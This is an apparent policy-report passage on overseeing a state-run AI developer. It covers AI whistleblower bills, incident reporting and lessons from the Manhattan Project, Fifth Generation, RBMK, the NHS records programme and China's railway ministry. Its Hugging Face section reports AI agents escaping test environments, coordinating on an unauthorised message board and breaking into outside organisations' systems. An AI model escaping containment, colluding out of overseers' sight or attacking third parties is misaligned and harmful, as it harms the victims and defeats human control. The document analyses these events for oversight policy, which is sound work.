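Staff at AI companies have already run into these gaps. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them weren't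 yet illegal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a danger. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

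The bill may not fully solve the problem of uncertain risks. Its sponsors refer to "substantial dangers" in the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), but Legal 500 describes the danger as "specific", which could exclude risks that are still uncertain. Staff of a public laboratory might need separate protection, because the bill is about AI companies.

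Another bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, would cover reprisals that a federal employee orders. For example, an official waiting for a late model might press the contractor to remove an engineer who keeps raising problems. This protection could matter as much as the AI bill for a single state-directed developer, because the government is its only customer. The Senate passed one version in April 2026 and another on 21 May (congress.wiki, *Record*, 2026).

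The House has moved slowly on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report safety incidents. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

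### The Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how a leading private developer handled a real emergency. During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents got out of the test environment and into the systems of other organisations. OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards during the test, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The dates below come from that roundup and from OpenAI's and METR's accounts.

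| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |
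| 28 August | OpenAI lets its largest planned training run go ahead |

The victim publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified the agents as its own. OpenAI found out a week after the attack ended and said so a day later. An employee's right to stop the test would have made no difference during that week unless somebody had recognised what was happening.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The evidence seems to have been in OpenAI's internal records. METR could hardly have made these counts or studied the agents' reasoning without them, so the company evidently gave it more than a summary. But OpenAI chose to give METR this access, and the report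 came out six weeks after the attack.

OpenAI also set its own terms for pausing. In early August it stopped internal Astra model work that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. It then paused reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for release and held back its largest planned run. No outside body had to approve the restart.

The August measures didn't prevent another escape. After an agent in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that run, and within five days it had paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, while the Press Trust of India linked it to the chatbot incident. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident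 that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI itself would therefore judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI wasn't unusually careless. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that were left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The Anadolu Agency reported that those tests dated back to April, so some of the victims may have waited months for an explanation.

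### Would a state developer have done better?

A single state developer would probably not have noticed the breach sooner, because that depended on someone reading the agents' records, and a government project could neglect this as easily as a company. But under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the first engineer to suspect the agents could have stopped every related test within minutes, and the board, not the developer, would have decided when to restart.

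A single state-directed developer might also have paused for longer, since no domestic rival could have overtaken it. However, OpenAI paused despite having rivals, and public embarrassment may have contributed to that decision. The leaders of a secret project who had promised a model to the armed forces would have faced less of that pressure.

A single state-directed developer would very likely have disclosed less about the Hugging Face break-in than OpenAI did. Hugging Face could still have announced the break-in, but it didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward. A government could have classified the developer's role, and outside investigators might then have needed security clearance and the public might never have seen their findings. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, perhaps partly because the first incident made other companies check their own tests.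 In a country with only one developer, there would be no other developers to run such checks.

Failing to report an incident would also be more dangerous for a state than for a company. If a government's AI agents broke into a foreign ministry's computers by accident, the foreign government could reasonably take it for an attack. The law should therefore require the developer to tell an outside incident officer within an hour of suspecting that a system has reached someone else's computers. That officer, not the developer's director, should decide how to warn the victim, with a deadline of perhaps 24 hours even if the project is secret.

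## What earlier state programmes show about success and failure

The nearest evidence on how a government might supervise a single AI developer comes from programmes in which a state concentrated some other difficult technology in a few hands. Five cases cover a useful range:

- The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs.
- Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to build intelligent computers in the 1980s.
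- The Soviet Union relied heavily on the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl.
- England's National Health Service (NHS) tried to give every patient an electronic record.
- China's Ministry of Railways built the world's largest high-speed network and also regulated it.

The table separates delivery from safety, because a government can get what it wanted from a programme that it supervised badly.

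| Question | Manhattan Project | Fifth Generation | Soviet RBMK | NHS records | Ministry of Railways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was the goal measurable? | Yes, a working bomb | Only for the hardware | Yes, gigawatts | Yes, a record for every patient by 2010 | Yes, track and speed |
| Did rival technical routes stay open? | Yes | Hardly | Yes, but officials chose badly between them | Partly, with one supplier per region | For trains, but not for control |
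| Could anyone independent refuse? | Almost nobody | Budget officials, on money | No | No, auditors could only report | No |
| Was money stable? | Yes, and almost unlimited | Fairly | Yes | Yes, under ten-year contracts | Until debts mounted |
| Could the state stop it? | Yes, but it carried on after its first reason had gone | Yes, at a planned end | Only by losing electricity | Yes, after nine years | It could halt building more easily than trains |
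| Did it deliver? | Yes, in three years | Prototypes that few people used | Yes, but late | Networks, but few hospital systems | Yes |
| Was it safe? | Fatal accidents and contamination | It posed no comparable danger | No | The auditors measured delivery | 40 people died in one crash |

### The Manhattan Project's expensive insurance

When the US Army took over the bomb project in 1942, nobody knew the best way to make enough material for a bomb. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, and a bomb needs the rarer uranium-235, which is chemically identical and only slightly lighter. The project tried to separate the two at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, using magnets, porous barriers and heat. At Hanford, it used reactors to make plutonium instead.

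None of the three uranium plants could finish the enrichment alone in time, so managers fed the partly enriched uranium from one into the next. In 1944 scientists discovered that plutonium from Hanford would react too early in the simple "gun" design they had planned for it. They switched to a harder design that squeezed the plutonium with explosives. If that had failed, they would still have had a uranium bomb.

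This insurance was expensive. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, roughly five times what its leaders had expected three years earlier. Chessen and Martell put the spending at about 0.4 percent of the economy a year. A rule like the Nunn-McCurdy Act would have forced a review long before the first test.

The government also needed industry. Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, explains that President Franklin Roosevelt enlisted DuPont and Union Carbide because federal officials lacked the technical and managerial capacity to do the work. The physicists wanted 1,500 fuel channels in the first Hanford reactor, but DuPont's engineers built 2,004 to leave a margin for error. Soon after the reactor started, in September 1944, a by-product of the reaction absorbed neutrons and shut it down. The extra channels let the engineers load enough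 uranium to overcome the problem.

Congress funded all this while knowing very little about it. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into war spending, agreed not to investigate the Hanford site after the secretary of war asked him not to. Officials told a few congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944, and those leaders helped get the money approved without debate. Truman received his first full briefing nearly two weeks after he became president.

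Secrecy endangered workers too. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. He told the army that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew what they were handling, and the army agreed to tell them. Other dangers remained. Two scientists at Los Alamos died after separate accidents with the same piece of plutonium, and Hanford released large amounts of radioactive iodine over the surrounding countryside.

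The Manhattan Project began because its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 American investigators found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. The work continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. A government that justifies an AI project by a foreign race should therefore decide in advance what it will do if the rival turns out to be far behind.

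### Japan's ten-year bet on logic

The Fifth Generation project is the only one of the five programmes that was about AI. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran it from 1982 to 1992 with about 100 young engineers and ¥54.15 billion ($417 million), according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The project's research institute, ICOT, borrowed staff from Japanese computer companies, usually for three years.

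ICOT chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given the rule that every bird has feathers and the fact that a robin is a bird, the computer can deduce that a robin has feathers. ICOT built computers that made many such deductions at once, and hoped they would lead to machines that could understand language and give expert advice.

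The project produced working computers. *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, ICOT's own account, calls the main computer the fastest symbol-processing machine. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the project for showing that logic could guide the design of machines and software, and for enormous gains from parallel processing.

Few people used the results. Gallaire writes in *Report on FGCS Project* that he had never expected the grandest aims to succeed, but was disappointed to find few real applications and no direct benefit to computer makers. The New York Times, in a story that San José State University reproduces, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and hadn't produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted.

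Even the favourable judgements should be treated with some caution. According to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop*, the Japanese participants in the final evaluation included people from MITI, ICOT and the companies involved, and the invited foreign scientists had cooperated with the project. These ties make the criticism from Gallaire and others more convincing, because they had little reason to be harsh.

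Sources disagree somewhat about whether the FGCS plan was too rigid. According to ICOT's history, officials divided the ten years into three stages, planned each stage only at the end of the last, and based the budget on the results. This resembles the staged funding that suits AI research. But *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* argues that MITI had put basic research into a framework for industrial development, with the length, phases, milestones and hardware largely settled in advance. The two accounts are compatible if officials could change the details at each stage but not the commitment to logic programming.

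Today's frontier models are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. Few experts expected this in 1982, so it would be unfair to blame MITI for failing to foresee it. But other researchers were free to pursue neural networks, and MITI's next big computing programme included them. If Japan had barred all AI research outside ICOT, it would have had fewer people able to switch to them.

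The project also had benefits that its targets didn't measure. According to the same evaluation, it raised Japan's scientific prestige and sent trained researchers back to industry. Another review, *FGCS Assessment* (1992), notes that ten years isn't long in basic research. Still, MITI ended the main project roughly on schedule, with a two-year follow-up, and no essential service collapsed as a result.

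### The fault that Chernobyl's operators didn't understand

The Soviet RBMK reactor programme was late but productive by the measure its planners cared about, generating capacity. In 1966 the government planned to build 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977, including 8 gigawatts from RBMKs. Only four RBMKs, with half the planned RBMK capacity, were running by the end of 1977, but 15 were running by April 1986.

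The best account of Soviet reactor safety is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency that is usually known as INSAG-7. It reprints a 1991 study by a Soviet commission, which describes how officials chose the reactor for Chernobyl. They compared three designs and found that the RBMK had the worst engineering and economic prospects. In 1968 they approved a gas-cooled reactor, but the next year they switched to the RBMK because equipment for it was easier to get.

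The RBMK reactor had two faults that made each other worse. The water that cooled the core also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going. If more of it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction could speed up and boil still more water.

The other fault was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to slow the reaction. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, with water beneath it when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction there. The rods also took 18 seconds to enter the core fully.

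Engineers discovered the rod problem in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one in Lithuania and the one at Chernobyl that later exploded. In December the institute in charge of the science warned the designers that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". In February 1984 the chief designer told every RBMK plant that he intended to limit how many rods operators could fully raise. The limit never came into force, and nobody redesigned the rods.

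The fault wasn't completely secret, but the operators hadn't been told why it mattered. Their instructions required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. They thought this was only to keep the power evenly spread, but it also determined whether an emergency shutdown would work. The computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate this number, and its display was about 50 metres from the control desk.

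During a test on 26 April 1986, the reactor's power fell far below the planned level. The staff raised it partway and continued the test with the equivalent of only eight control rods in the core, according to calculations made after the accident. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and three seconds later alarms signalled that power was rising dangerously fast. The reactor exploded within seconds. Thirty workers and firefighters died in the next few months.

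An earlier warning came in 1975, when an accident at an RBMK reactor near Leningrad released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. A ministry commission seems to have understood that the design was at fault, because in 1976 it recommended work on a faster shutdown system. The ministry didn't carry out the recommendation, and plant managers never learned the real cause.

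The nuclear regulator could hardly have forced a correction. Until 1984 it was part of the ministry that designed the reactor, and after that it still belonged to the same state authorities that built nuclear plants and generated the electricity. It had approved a safety report that didn't list the design's violations of Soviet rules. Bonuses and penalties for plant staff also favoured electricity production over safety.

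In 1986 Soviet officials told the IAEA that the operators were to blame for the Chernobyl accident, and its advisers largely accepted that account. INSAG-7 later moved much of the blame to the reactor's design and the system of regulation, though it still criticised the operators for changing the test as they went along. Some technical details remain in dispute. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test, rejected the idea that high water flow had made the reactor unstable. He had an interest in clearing himself, but the argument that designers left a known fault uncorrected doesn't depend on whether he was right about the water flow.

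### England's four suppliers become two

The NHS programme began in 2002 and had a budget of £11.4 billion. In 2003 and 2004 the Department of Health awarded ten-year contracts worth about £5 billion to Accenture, BT, Fujitsu and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), according to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). Each company was the main supplier of detailed patient records for its own part of England, so most hospitals had only one supplier even though the department had four.

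Accenture expected to lose $450 million and left, and CSC took over its regions. Fujitsu wanted more money for what it called new requirements, but the department said most were repairs to a system that didn't work properly. The department ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008 and gave some of the work to BT. Installing three hospital systems under BT's deal cost about 47 percent more than installing the same system in London, although BT said it was delivering them differently.

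In 2009 a parliamentary committee warned that having only two suppliers could weaken the department's bargaining position. The following year the department removed all 1,243 family-doctor practices and about half of the hospitals from BT's work in London. The price fell by only £73 million out of £1,021 million, or 7 percent, partly because BT now had to adapt the system to each hospital. But the department couldn't give auditors a full breakdown of the costs, so nobody outside it could tell whether the new price was fair.

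By March 2011 hospitals had received 19 of the 122 systems the department still planned. The department had paid the records suppliers about £1.8 billion but couldn't say how much each system had cost. The suppliers gave auditors figures that didn't match the ones the department had provided a day earlier.

Independent auditing didn't stop the programme from being too optimistic. In 2006 auditors advised the department not to give up its vision of fully integrated records. The National Audit Office's 2008 progress report found that the original timetable was unachievable but that the vision still appeared feasible. By 2011 the auditors had concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on records wasn't value for money, and they had no confidence that the remaining £4.3 billion would be better spent (Public Finance, *Delayed NHS electronic records 'not value for money'*). The committee's chair, Margaret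 Hodge, called a one-size-fits-all system "unworkable" in UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011).

In September 2011, after a review by the government's Major Projects Authority, ministers announced they would break the programme up into separate parts. The useful parts included a national broadband network and a system for sharing X-rays. Hospitals whose doctors worked differently could use the same network, but not the same patient records system.

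After the programme closed, it was still unclear what it had achieved. The committee had asked for a statement of its benefits up to March 2011. The National Audit Office (2013) reports that the department instead produced a draft in July 2012, which covered a later period and included forecasts of future benefits. A government that may have to close an AI project should require the developer to keep a record of the benefits achieved from the beginning.

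### China's railway ministry regulated itself

China's Ministry of Railways planned and built lines, ran trains and supervised their safety. It expanded the high-speed network very quickly, partly by borrowing. By June 2011 it owed 2.1 trillion yuan, almost 50% more than at the end of 2009, according to an article on the blog China News View (2011).

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near the city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Railway Gazette reports that a fuse had failed in a signalling unit, which then showed a green light for an occupied stretch of track. A technician had noticed three faulty signals nearby but missed the one showing green.

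The Chinese government's inquiry into the July 2011 bullet train crash found serious design flaws in the signal equipment and a series of mistakes in how the railway ministry had bought it, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011). Caixin's *July 23 Train Crash Report Released* (2011) lists the three people the inquiry held most responsible, who were senior figures at both the buyer and the supplier: the former railway minister, the ministry's deputy chief engineer and the chairman of the company that supplied the signals.

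In February, before the crash, the minister, Liu Zhijun, had lost his job over corruption allegations. In April his successor announced a cut in top speed from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour, largely because of fears that corruption had made new lines unsafe, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). The lower speed limit didn't remove the faulty signals.

After the crash, the ministry restricted speeds further, halted railway construction and recalled the faulty equipment (Xin 2011, *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*). The government could have taken these steps earlier, but no regulator outside the ministry had the authority to insist on them.

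The official findings are useful but not independent. The inquiry missed its legal deadline, and Scientific American's *Bullet Train Crash and Bus Fire in China Raise Questions about Transit* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the government had told state media how to cover the crash. But the inquiry also criticised the ministry's rescue effort and its delay in informing the public, according to SHINE's *54 officials punished for deadly bullet train crash*. Those criticisms are fairly credible because they embarrassed the state.

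In March 2013 China abolished its railway ministry. A new state company took over the trains, the track and the debt, a separate administration took over safety regulation, and the transport ministry took over planning. The high-speed network has since grown to several times its 2011 length without another crash as deadly as the one at Wenzhou that year. The break-up may have helped, but so may better signals and lower speeds. The safety regulator and the company still answer to the same national government.

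### Which conditions recur?

A measurable goal helps officials tell whether a programme is delivering. The Manhattan Project had to produce an explosion, whereas MITI and its critics could argue for years about what counted as an intelligent computer. But the NHS programme also had a clear goal and missed it. Measurable goals can also make a programme less safe. Soviet managers could count electricity output every day but had no comparable figure for the risk of a reactor explosion. A government that sets an AI developer a target for capability should also set one for how quickly the developer corrects known faults.

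Pursuing several technical approaches at once is most valuable when experts can't predict which will work. The Apollo programme succeeded with a single method of landing on the Moon, which NASA chose in 1962. Its engineers could compare the alternatives on paper, which the designers of the first uranium plants couldn't do with much confidence. AI research looks more like the uranium problem. Having several suppliers also helps only if one can replace another, as the NHS discovered when Fujitsu left.

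The reactor and railway programmes most clearly needed an outsider who could refuse approval. INSAG-7 argues that independent reviewers would surely have found the RBMK's design faults. That is plausible, but the designers already knew about the fault in the control rods, so they more importantly needed someone who could keep the reactors shut down until the fault was fixed. Naval Reactors has an excellent record without a separate regulator, though, and the FAA approved the 737 MAX despite having the power to refuse. Independence therefore seems to help most when the outsider also understands the technology, and when the people inside the programme can't be trusted to stop themselves.

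Stable funding only partly explains why some programmes succeeded. It let the Manhattan Project build several expensive plants at once, but Japan's project also had fairly secure funding and produced little that industry wanted. Easy borrowing let China's railway ministry keep building while problems accumulated. Long-term funding probably helps researchers who have a promising idea, but officials still need another way to judge whether the idea is promising.

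A state finds it easier to stop a programme that few people depend on. Japan could end its computer project quietly, while the three surviving reactors at Chernobyl went back into service and the last one ran until 2000. A state can still stop a programme that many people depend on if it has a substitute. Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident in 2011, although they had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, and used gas, oil and coal plants instead. An AI developer will be harder to stop once the army, hospitals and tax offices all use its models, so each of them needs a way to work without the newest model.

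The people who operate a dangerous system also need to know its faults. Chernobyl's operators didn't, and the pilots of the 737 MAX had a similar problem. Secrecy makes this harder but not impossible, as the change at Oak Ridge showed. An AI project could keep its weights secret from nearly everyone and still tell its operators what went wrong in every earlier test.

### What five cases can't prove

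These five cases are famous, partly because they succeeded or failed dramatically, and they left unusually good records. A state programme that worked quietly, or that officials cancelled before anyone noticed, would be much less likely to appear here. The cases therefore can't show how often such programmes succeed.

It is also easy to find patterns by accident. Suppose a condition has no effect and is equally likely to be present or absent in any programme. The chance that it is present in every success and absent in every failure among five cases is 1 in 32. If somebody tries ten unrelated conditions, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is:

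1 − (31/32)¹⁰ ≈ 27 percent

The real cases differ in many more than ten ways. The Manhattan Project pursued several technical routes, but it also took place during a world war and had an almost unlimited budget and many of the world's best physicists. We can't tell from its success alone which of these mattered.

Evidence about causes is better when it follows a decision from beginning to end. The Soviet documents show that engineers found the rod fault and designers proposed changes, but nobody made them, and the feared conditions then occurred during the test. This is strong evidence that better supervision could have prevented the accident, but much weaker evidence that the same supervisory arrangement would work for another technology.

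### How AI differs

A Manhattan Project for AI would start from a different position than the original. Poneman points out that private companies already hold most of the expertise, investment and intellectual property in AI, so a government would have to bring them in or take over from them. Chessen and Martell add that the wartime project aimed at one use, while AI has thousands. Officials could not rely on a single test, like the explosion in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, to know that the developer had finished.

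AI is also easier to steal. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed plans for the plutonium bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium, and they didn't test a bomb until August 1949. A thief who copied a model's weights would already have the finished product. The old programmes are therefore a poor guide to how much time a government would have after a theft.

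Like AI models, reactors could surprise the people who built them. Engineers found both the Hanford problem and the RBMK rod fault only after starting a reactor. But they could explain each problem with known physics and make the same repair at every similar reactor. An AI developer may train a model out of one dangerous behaviour without knowing why it appeared or whether the model has others.

The biggest difference may be speed. Poneman notes that the Department of Energy has traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD now plan new AI chips every year. AI systems could speed up research further by helping to design their successors, which no railway or reactor could do. Suppose a developer takes a year to build one generation of models and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. It would finish five generations in:

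12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 23.25 months

This is an extreme case, because shortages of chips, electricity or useful experiments could slow the work. But Soviet officials discovered the rod fault almost two and a half years before the explosion, and the NHS programme ran for five years after auditors first reported delays. A supervisor who took that long to act on a warning about an AI model might by then be supervising a very different system.
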